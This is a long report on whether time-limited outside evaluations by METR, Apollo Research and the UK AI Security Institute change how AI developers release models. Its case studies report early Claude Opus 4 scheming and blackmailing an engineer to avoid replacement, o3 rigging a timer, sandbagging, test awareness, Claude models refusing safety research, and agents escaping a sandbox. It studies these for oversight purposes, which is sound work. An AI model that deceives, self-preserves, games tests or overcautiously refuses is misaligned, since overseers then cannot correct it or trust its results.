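# Do Fixed-Term External Evaluators Change How AI Developers Release Models?

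## How AI models are tested and released, and what would count as a change

External evaluation of an AI model means that an organisation outside the company that built it tests the model or reviews the company's own safety work. Developers have allowed this since about the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, and by mid-2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given at least one outside group access to unreleased models. Evaluators look mainly for abilities that could lead to very large harm, such as helping with biological weapons, breaking into computer systems, or acting outside human control. Two of the best-known evaluators are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models.

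Most external testing of AI models is temporary. An evaluator agrees on a scope and an end date with the developer, tests for days, weeks or months, hands over its findings and loses its access. People who follow the field disagree about whether these fixed-term engagements change how a developer decides on releases or only lead to fixes in the one model tested.

### From checkpoint to launch

Developers train a large language model in a run that can last for months, saving copies called checkpoints along the way. Outside testers often receive a checkpoint rather than the finished model, because the developer is still training the model and tuning its safeguards while they work. The released model may therefore lack some flaws the testers found and have new ones that appeared after testing ended.

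In a capability test, the tester tries to find out what the model can do at its best. In a safeguard test, the tester tries to get past the protections around the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Capability testers often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, because refusals hide what the model can do. Results also depend heavily on effort, so a low score from a brief test can simply mean that the testers ran out of time or money. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on a simulated computer network. When the institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

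An internal body then reviews the case for release. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. Under its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" capability level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. High means the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the level above it, "Critical", means it could open new ones. The group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy gave the equivalent decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who worked from a written report on the model's capabilities.

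Elsewhere it is often hard to tell who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause in development, and the researchers could not establish who held a veto. The scores cover only written policies, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. Still, the vagueness makes it difficult for an outside evaluator to change a decision, because the evaluator may not know who makes it.

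The developer also writes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards and sometimes summarises what outsiders found. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies adopt such documents unevenly. Launch comes last, and the developer can postpone it, restrict the model to chosen customers or leave out a risky feature.

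### Why internal use counts as a release

Outsiders long timed their tests of a model to its public launch, but the view that launch is the moment that matters has lost ground. A January 2025 essay listed in METR's *Updates* explains why testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. Launch tests can come too late because a developer's own staff use a new model before any customer does. They may let it write code or run experiments inside the company's systems, where a misbehaving model could do damage that a launch review would not prevent.

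METR later looked for this danger directly in the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents (models that act through tools over many steps) in use inside these companies could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", and had a motive to do so. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that keeps working on its own without any person knowing about it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research argued in September that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught such an incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was making the case for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, and it has an interest in that market.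 Its point about timing is still hard to dispute, because a test that begins after development ends cannot prevent incidents during development.

Company policy and law now both extend to models that have not been released to the public. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to launch it. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover internal deployment. Letting employees use a model is therefore a release decision, even if customers never learn of it.

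### Who does the testing

The developer's internal safety team works with a model for the longest time. Its members are employees who can follow the model through training, and they advise on whether to release it. Contractors do specific pieces of work under commercial terms. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists among the research group's clients OpenAI, for which it developed a mathematics benchmark, and Google DeepMind, for which it evaluated models. Non-profits such as METR do similar work funded by grants and donations. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models with public money. They are standing evaluators, meaning that they have continuing funding and test one release after another, whereas a contractor or non-profit usually has to negotiate access again each time.

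OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of external work, and outsiders use the model in only two of them. In an independent evaluation, the outside team applies its own methods to an early checkpoint. In a methodology review, the team checks the developer's experiments without repeating them, which suits tests that need more computing power than an outsider has. In expert probing, specialists try tasks from their field and score how useful the model's answers would be to a novice. Biologists did this for GPT-5, testing a helpful-only model on scenarios they had devised.

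### What a fixed-term engagement looks like

An engagement starts by defining which model, risk and questions it will cover. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the developer gives them a secure connection to a checkpoint. Depending on the scope, the developer may also provide a helpful-only version, some of its own test results, or the model's chain of thought, which is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Apollo and METR have used chains of thought in their tests of OpenAI models since GPT-5, because they may contain the only evidence that a model is deliberately underperforming.

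The evaluator also restricts information among its own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know the timetable and which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename.

The evaluator then has an access window, the time between first access and the date the findings are due. This window is often short. Two of METR's engagements in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, lasted three weeks each. At the end, the evaluator delivers a report. In its playbook, OpenAI recommends that such a report state the claim under test, the exact system and budget, and the checks for distortions, such as whether the model got its score by exploiting a loophole in the task.

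The developer reads the report before the public does and has considerable power over what is published. OpenAI has released excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which let a tester publish for non-commercial purposes only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. OpenAI says this review protects confidential information and checks factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular. The excerpts define confidential information to include the outputs of "non-public models", meaning any version or snapshot that the general public does not have on the day the tester wants to publish. If a tester finds a flaw in an early checkpoint and OpenAI fixes it before launch, the flawed version never becomes public, and the tester needs OpenAI's permission to describe what it found. Flaws that were successfully fixed are therefore among the findings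 most likely to go unpublished. Another excerpt limits confidentiality to two years, except for trade secrets.

### Who pays

Evaluators receive fees, free computing, philanthropic grants and public funds, and a single organisation may rely on several of these at once.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. No payment depends on the result. Apollo Research generally asks clients for a fair market price and turns down work whose pay depends on the outcome, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It also refuses unrelated grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

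Fees are only part of Apollo's income. Its philanthropic support includes a $2,178,700 grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research General Support*). It was also one of eleven recipients that shared more than $5 million from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The Forum is an association of AI developers, so its grants fall between charity and industry funding. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and that it had raised a first round of investment to build tools for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It planned to offer these tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. Some of the developers it evaluates could therefore become its software customers, a possibility not mentioned in the conflict rules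 it had published two months earlier.

METR, by contrast, lives on donations. It has accepted no money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its share at about $17 million, out of $38 million for a joint programme with the research institute RAND. In August 2026 METR reported new commitments of around $71 million over six months. Money may no longer be its constraint. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR had around 35 employees, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, had said it was short of talent, not funds, even before it secured all of these commitments.

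METR takes no fee from developers, but it does accept large amounts of free model use for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, and it could lose work if a developer withdrew access. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its first tests with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, for which the companies gave it non-public access and computing credits, and regretted that it had no formal arrangements or guaranteed access.

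Public money pays for the government institutes and also reaches METR, which receives funding from the UK institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Experiments in other industries suggest that whoever pays an auditor can influence what the auditor reports, so it matters how evaluators are funded.

### Four kinds of change

An invented case helps to separate the things that people mean when they say an evaluation "made a difference". A developer called Larkfield gives an outside evaluator, Tarn, three weeks with a checkpoint of its next model. In the second week Tarn's staff discover that the filter against requests for malicious software fails whenever a user splits the request across several uploaded files. Larkfield could respond in any of these ways:

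- It could make a one-off fix. Engineers patch the filter so that it reads the files together, and the launch goes ahead on the planned date. The release process stays as it was.
- It could change a document. Larkfield launches with the weakness in place and adds a paragraph about it to the system card.
- It could change the release decision. Larkfield delays the launch by a fortnight, or launches without file uploads, or cancels.
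- It could change a procedure. Larkfield adds split-file attacks to the tests that every model must pass before the review body meets.

Real responses combine these kinds of change. A company may patch the filter, delay the launch while it does so, and write up the episode. The kinds also differ in how much they matter later. If another team builds the filter for Larkfield's next model, the patch may protect nobody, and a delay affects only one launch. A new paragraph usually matters least, unless it is in the company's safety framework. Under SB-53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

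A change is lasting if the developer still follows it at a later release, after the engagement that prompted it has ended. Larkfield's change would count if the company put its next model through the split-file test long after Tarn had left. An announcement is not enough, and neither is a new rule that the company has applied only once. This standard is strict on recent cases, because a developer that adopted a procedure in the autumn of 2026 may not have released a second model under it yet.

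### Why cause is hard to show

Even if Larkfield's next model goes through the new test, Tarn may not be the reason. Larkfield's own security team may have been planning the same test for months, in which case Tarn's finding either brought it forward by a few weeks or had no effect. An outsider who sees only that the change followed the finding cannot tell whether the finding caused the test, sped it up or made no difference.

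OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows how hard it is to attribute a change to a single cause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It said these had "added urgency" to the company's work on monitoring and containment, which implies that the work was already under way. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change was due to the incident, the evidence about Astra or the earlier plan. Legal deadlines may also have contributed. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI, so a procedure that appeared that summer might have resulted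 more from legal requirements than from testing.

Developers also choose who tests them. A company that is ready to improve its filters will tend to invite people who are good at breaking them, so any improvement that follows would reflect that readiness as much as the evaluators' visit. Anthropic still selects the external reviewers for its risk reports, but it says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, has had to approve the choice and can request such a review itself.

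Selective disclosure can make evaluators' influence look smaller or larger than it was. Confidentiality can hide a real fix, as the contract terms on unreleased snapshots show, and a developer may also claim an influence that it never specifies. In a filing for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI described its model reviews as "informed by" tests from METR, Apollo and the British and American institutes. That phrase could cover anything from reading a report to stopping a launch because of a finding. Changes to safety frameworks are similarly hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification, and where a company keeps no log of its changes and reasons, outsiders have little evidence to explain them.

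Better evidence would be a dated finding, a list of what the developer accepted and rejected, and the reasons. OpenAI came close to this with gpt-oss, a model it released in 2025 for anyone to download and modify. Its staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate the worst a malicious user might achieve, and over several weeks they asked outside assessors to criticise the method. OpenAI changed the final experiments in response to the assessors' recommendations, recorded which ones it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others. This links particular changes to particular advice much more clearly than a phrase like "informed by" does. However, the record covers only one release, and whether the advice had a lasting effect depends on how OpenAI tests its next model of that kind.

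## Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. The accompanying system card included Apollo Research's advice against deploying an earlier version of the model. Outsiders can follow this case further than most because Apollo also tested the released model later, and Anthropic has since published system cards for a series of Claude models.

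### What Apollo tested and found

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment, and gave Apollo an early checkpoint. Apollo looked for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers or users do not share. Its tests place the model in an invented company with files and tools, where it finds evidence that the company's plans conflict with its goal. The model then has a chance to interfere, for instance by copying itself over the system due to replace it.

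*More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) explains that Apollo used different versions of its tests because how often a model schemes depends partly on how hard the instructions push it. The instructions tell the model that nothing matters except its goal in the "strong goal nudge" version, and only state the goal in the "no nudge" version. One test also has a version with no goal, which checks whether the model will deliberately answer badly to stop its developers from removing its abilities.

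The early Opus 4 used strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before, and it schemed at least occasionally on almost every test, even without being nudged to. In the most extreme transcript, the model was working for a fictional farming company and favoured an animal welfare strategy. It forged a "legally binding" commitment to that strategy with made-up signatories, drafted a press release announcing it, hid copies of itself, and wrote scripts meant to restore its preferred rules after its removal. Apollo thought the plan would probably have failed even in this simple setting, partly because the model had misconfigured a scheduled task.

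Apollo advised against deploying the early Claude Opus 4 checkpoint "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often when deception was useful. Apollo did not think the checkpoint was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models.

The date in that transcript is 29 April 2025, about three weeks before the launch on 22 May. Apollo gave its scenarios believable dates, so the test probably took place around then and left little time for a second round.

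### What Anthropic did before launch

Anthropic responded to Apollo's findings in the system card, calling the increase over its previous model "highly concerning" and saying its own staff had already seen much the same behaviour. It also had reservations about the tests, because most included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", none used a typical prompt for a helpful assistant, and details such as a firm named "SocialMedia Co." made the scenarios look artificial.

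Anthropic thought the main cause was that the checkpoint was too obedient to harmful system prompts. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a business or software developer puts before a conversation. Early checkpoints followed system prompts even when the instructions called for planning terrorist attacks. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset but did not think the omission was the only cause, and it had to make several other changes to training before the problem largely went away.

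Nobody repeated Apollo's tests on the finished model before launch. Anthropic relied instead on its own automated audit, in which one AI model plays the user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. Based on that audit, it believed that the final Opus 4 behaved roughly like other released models in such scenarios. Anthropic could not have rerun Apollo's tests because Apollo had not shared their full details, as Anthropic disclosed later that year in a pilot report on sabotage risk. Apollo had good reason to keep them secret, since a developer that has the tests may end up training on them, and the model then does well on the tests without behaving better elsewhere. In the pilot report, Anthropic acknowledged that it had trained Opus 4 on a few dozen prompts made with its own audit tool, though it argued that this was too few to affect the results. Because Apollo's tests were secret,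 only Apollo could check whether the fix had worked on the behaviour it had reported.

The advice had no obvious place in Anthropic's release procedure either. The company's policy required tests in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and autonomous capabilities. Anthropic then set safeguards according to the results. A high rate of deception did not by itself trigger any action. Anthropic launched Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make weapons. Anthropic's account of the release decision mentions neither Apollo's advice nor a delay.

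Anthropic followed the advice in the literal sense that it never released the checkpoint Apollo had tested. This is weak evidence that the advice influenced Anthropic, which was still training the model and probably would not have released an early checkpoint anyway. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic followed the advice about internal use, because its staff tried Opus 4 before launch and the company did not say in its reply to Apollo whether they had used that checkpoint.

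### What Apollo's retest found

Apollo published results for the released model on 19 June, four weeks after customers got access to it. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo compared the released model with the early checkpoint. Across seven tasks, the released model schemed about half as often as the checkpoint when the instructions contained no nudge. With a strong nudge, Apollo found no significant change, as the released model did better on four tasks and worse on three.

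These results support only part of Anthropic's explanation. If obedience to the system prompt had caused most of the scheming, the repair should have helped most where the prompts were most forceful, but it made no measurable difference there. One possible reason is that Anthropic had trained the model to resist harmful instructions, whereas many of Apollo's prompts set a harmless goal, such as promoting renewable energy, and only the method of reaching it was bad. Anthropic's belief that the final model was in line with others also looks too favourable. Even without a nudge, it schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. In one of Anthropic's own scenarios, the model threatened in 84% of runs to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, even when the replacement was to have the same values. Earlier models did this less often.

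Apollo later wrote that it remained unsure whether its advice had been right or overly cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model, what safeguards the model would have, or how strict the company's security would be, and it could not tell how behaviour in simple invented scenarios would carry over to real use. Apollo now described the advice as a "soft recommendation" to investigate further and do more safety training before deployment, and it offered new wording to reflect this. The new wording is more useful to a developer because it specifies the work to be done. It is also easier to satisfy, since a company can do more training and still launch on the planned date.

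### Did outside testers return?

Anthropic apparently did not ask Apollo back for its next release after the advice, Claude Opus 4.1. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) for that model, published in August, has a chapter on alignment and welfare that covers Anthropic's automated audit, its own tests for harmful behaviour by agents and a welfare update, but has no section for an outside tester. Opus 4.1 is also missing from the list of system-card tests on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page. A defender of Anthropic could answer that Opus 4.1 was a modest update.

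Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic launched on 29 September 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* acknowledges that both produced their summaries "on fairly short notice". The institute first got access on 22 September, a week before launch. The testers received late checkpoints, and Anthropic found no significant differences between them and the released model on the behaviour under study. This was an improvement on Opus 4, for which Apollo had tested a version that customers would never use.

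The results were also much better. The new checkpoint Apollo tested deceived in 0% of cases across the tasks, against up to 12% for the comparison models. But Apollo could not rule out that the rate was low partly because the model suspected it was being tested. The model clearly referred to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1, and in some tests it was more honest when its reasoning showed this suspicion.

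### When the model recognises the test

Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It matters particularly for scheming tests, which are meant to catch models that behave well only under observation. Anthropic met the same problem in its own automated audit, where Sonnet 4.5 refused or remarked on the setting in about 13% of conversations. Anthropic called this an "urgent sign" that its scenarios had to become more realistic. It still considered the model safe, partly because behaviour in tests matched what staff and pilot users saw in practice. An outside tester with a few days' access has no such record of ordinary use to compare against.

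Apollo could not reach any conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 because of the model's evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a summary that Apollo helped write. Apollo received checkpoints on 24 and 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model commented on being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial new experiments. Designing these would have taken significant time, and Apollo chose not to give a formal assessment. According to the summary, readers should not treat the test as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

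The UK institute tested the same model for three working days and did report results. It found no sabotage of safety research in its scenarios. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for the two previous models. But when the institute showed the model two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. The low rate of mentions is therefore poor evidence that the model took the institute's scenarios for real work.

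More time would help with this, though it would not solve it completely. Apollo had earlier patched flaws that gave its scenarios away, such as files far too small to hold a model, and each repair meant reworking the tests. Deeper access would also help. Anthropic's researchers could suppress the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent being tested and then rerun their audits, but that requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders on a short engagement rarely have. The difficulty extends beyond Anthropic. In May 2026, Apollo recorded its highest rate of evaluation awareness to date in Meta's Muse Spark, although in that case it still published findings.

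Anthropic did not postpone Opus 4.6 to give Apollo time for new experiments. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on an online forum, objects that the company treated Apollo's failure to reach a result as a "non-event". The criticism is a little unfair about disclosure, since Anthropic gave the failed test its own heading and said plainly that it was inconclusive. But it seems accurate about the launch, because the test had no visible effect on whether or when the model came out.

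### After Opus 4.6

Apollo's list contained no Claude model after Opus 4.6 as of early August 2026, although Apollo had tested three more OpenAI models by then. The British institute continued to test Claude models. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses the British institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model did not begin sabotage on its own, but the results differed significantly in "continuation" tests, where the model carries on with work already under way. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, but attributed that decision to a large increase in capabilities.

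Its successor Mythos 5 did worse. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Anthropic published the institute's finding that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. But in September, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had not gone to the institute before release. METR did test how far the new models could automate AI research, and Anthropic reported that the results agreed with its own.

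### One-off fix or precedent?

One view is that this was a one-off fix, and that Apollo's evaluation did no more than change one document and perhaps hasten the repair. Anthropic's staff had seen the behaviour before Apollo reported it and found the missing dataset themselves, so they might have made the same repair without Apollo. There is no sign that the launch was delayed. Apollo could confirm only afterwards that the repair had partly worked, and Anthropic's next model came out without an Apollo test. By early 2026, Apollo had less than two weeks with a new model and reached no conclusion.

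The argument that this episode set a precedent is based on that document. Anthropic had no evident obligation to publish Apollo's advice, yet it did so in Apollo's own words on the day of a major launch. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that Google and OpenAI had been criticized for publishing safety documents late or not at all. Anthropic then kept publishing what outsiders wrote, including Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 and the institute's finding on Mythos 5. Publishing the advice also let readers check the fix, because they knew of an earlier checkpoint to compare with the released model.

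The precedent of publishing adverse findings has lasted, but it remains untested for adverse advice. In the summaries for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, neither Apollo nor the British institute recommended for or against release, so Anthropic had no such advice to publish. The publicity may have made evaluators more careful about giving it. Apollo promised more targeted recommendations because developers and the public had sometimes misunderstood its Opus 4 recommendation. In its list of past tests, Apollo now describes the Opus 4 result without mentioning that it advised against deployment.

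A smaller episode comes closer to a lasting change in procedure. Before Opus 4.6, the British institute had found that Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic then built a test for such refusals and ran it on Opus 4.6. The institute's own tests before launch showed refusals falling from 60% for Opus 4.5 to 26% for Opus 4.6. Apollo, by contrast, retested Opus 4 only after the model went on sale.

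## METR's deadline tests of OpenAI models, 2023 to 2026

The Apollo case depends mainly on one recommendation. METR has worked with OpenAI through many more releases, so its record shows whether an evaluator gains access, time or influence by returning to the same developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its model evaluations. Nine of the reports, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, cover OpenAI models that METR tested in partnership with the company.

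METR mostly tests whether a model can do long technical tasks without help. Since 2025 its main measure has been the "50% time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Five of the engagements compare as follows.

| Model and report date | Access window | What OpenAI provided | What METR could not establish | Effect on the release |
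|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Length not given | Several early versions, without fine-tuning or the final version | How dangerous the launched version was | None known |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints and some internal test results | Whether the models were hiding abilities | None known |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 weeks | All the key background METR requested, and reasoning traces in some tests | Whether its tests would expose a more capable model that underperformed on purpose | None known |
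| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 weeks | Two checkpoints, some reasoning traces and written assurances | Whether the assurances were true | None known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Length not given | The final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire | A robust time horizon | Limited launch first, at the US government's request |

### GPT-4 and the word "audit"

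In 2023 METR was still a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and OpenAI included it among the outside experts who tried out early versions of GPT-4. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the version that customers would use. That version could handle longer texts and solved problems better, and weaknesses of this kind had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the team would have to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge the model's most worrying abilities. OpenAI therefore launched GPT-4 before anyone outside the company had reliably judged them.

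Some people came to think of METR as an auditor. In its 2024 statement, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. A non-disclosure agreement covered the work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR also did not think it had enough access for a proper evaluation. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a decision to deploy, so OpenAI could have ignored an alarming result without breaking any promise to METR.

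METR also said that its top priority was to develop the science of evaluation, so that governments, companies or other testers could use its methods. By that standard, a test can succeed without changing the release if it improves the next test. This is a reasonable aim for a research group, but meeting it would not show whether outsiders had any say over GPT-4.

### One week, then fifteen days

METR often could not reach a firm conclusion in its next tests. In September 2024 it found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did no better on its tasks than the best public model it had tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A developer deciding on a release most needs to know the upper limit of what the model could do.

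METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025. Its work on o3 and o4-mini, released that April, lasted 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card for the two models. METR again had earlier checkpoints, along with some of OpenAI's internal results and help interpreting METR's own test results.

METR's test of o3 gave OpenAI useful information about reward hacking, which means tampering with a test to get a high score. o3 tried this in roughly 1% of attempts. One task asked the model to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 experiments, o3 interfered with the scoring instead, for example by replacing the timer so that it recorded an impossibly short time. A model that cheats to score higher might also deliberately score lower, which researchers call sandbagging. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in what o3 wrote, but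 the evidence might have been in the model's internal reasoning. METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, and OpenAI released it.

Five days before that launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's account came from eight people familiar with the matter and covered both OpenAI's staff and outside groups (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change "reckless".

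When the news site Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's o3 system card is more informative on this point because it gives a number. METR's 15 days were longer than the shortest periods in the story, though its week with GPT-4.5 fits the reported pattern well. METR's record does not establish that its own testing time had shrunk since 2023, because the six months covered all of GPT-4's testing and METR may have had the model for only part of that period.

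### What a deadline costs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) compares short and long access windows, counting one to three weeks as short. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading developer that had given outsiders more than 20.

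The difference is easiest to see in person-days. Five evaluators working for one week have 5 × 5 = 25 person-days. The same five people have 5 × 20 = 100 person-days in a window of 20 business days. A three-week window, like the one for GPT-5, would give them 75. (METR's actual teams may have been larger or smaller.)

A window four times as long allows more than four times as much useful testing, because some tasks take the same time in any window. If the team needs two days to connect to the model and check that its tests run properly, and one day to write up the results, one week leaves two days of testing, or 10 person-days. Twenty business days leave 17 days, or 85 person-days, which is more than eight times as much.

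Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators on short engagements to rely on existing methods such as public benchmarks, shared prompt collections and basic attempts to get around the safeguards. These can expose obvious weaknesses and give a rough idea of what the model can do. With 20 business days, evaluators can design new tests, adapt old ones to the model and build software that helps it perform at its best. They can also repeat tests that failed for technical reasons and run each test more often to reduce statistical noise. Some experimental methods that work on the model's internal states would probably take longer.

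A bigger team makes up for only part of the lost time. Twenty evaluators have 100 person-days in a five-day week, but if they discover on Thursday that a test is broken, they have one day left to fix it, rerun it and study the results.

Short windows also have advantages. They fit release schedules, require less of the developer's staff, who have to supervise the evaluators, and can give the public some confidence that a model's abilities are within acceptable limits. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a model may change a great deal during the 20 business days before release, so evaluators may end up with results for a version that nobody will use. This happened when Apollo tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4. This argument is weaker if the developer can send a newer checkpoint halfway through, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model.

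METR's record of that engagement shows how a replacement checkpoint can delay testing. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second one was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published the final one on 19 November. Apart from results marked as coming from an early checkpoint, everything in the published report dates from after the bug notice, so most of METR's two weeks had passed before it could collect its main results.

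Deeper access can partly make up for a shortage of time. For example, evaluators who can see the probability a model gives to each possible next token need fewer runs to get a steady result. Background information from the developer also helps them interpret what they find. But Charnock and colleagues warn that extra information is less useful in a short evaluation, because evaluators may not have time to use it.

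### Written answers from OpenAI

The GPT-5 test relied heavily on information from OpenAI. METR had three weeks and, according to OpenAI's system card, received all the key background it asked for. Much of this came through a new "assurance checklist" of questions about things METR could not inspect. Among other answers, OpenAI said it had not directly trained GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning and knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's main results. It also said it knew of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance.

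METR could also see GPT-5's reasoning in some tests. It used another AI model to check 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. When METR staff read some of the reasoning themselves, they found that it sometimes identified the run as a test and in one case correctly named the METR task.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, strategically mislead its developers about its abilities, or copy itself and survive outside human control. It expected this to remain true for further development up to about the size of the step from o3 to GPT-5, so the conclusion could extend to models that did not exist yet. METR called the evaluation a "big step forward" in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) and credited the checklist with raising its confidence.

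The timing was still poor for influencing OpenAI. METR said that if it had found significant risks, the best time to act would have passed before it got access, because those risks apply as soon as a company uses the model internally or someone steals it. It did give OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025, six days before it published its evaluation. That report would help show whether METR's findings changed anything in the final week, but Lucas Sato of METR later listed "some additional context" about it among the material removed from the public version. He said none of the removals affected METR's conclusions or tone.

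METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and acknowledged its main weakness, which was that METR had assumed OpenAI's answers were true without verifying them. It also did not assess the risk that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which it had assessed for GPT-5. METR had found it hard to decide what such an assessment should cover, and thought a convincing one might require much closer work with the developer. A developer has good reason to answer an evaluator's questions honestly, since a false answer could come to light later, but a test that relies on those answers is less independent than one in which the evaluator can check them.

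### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

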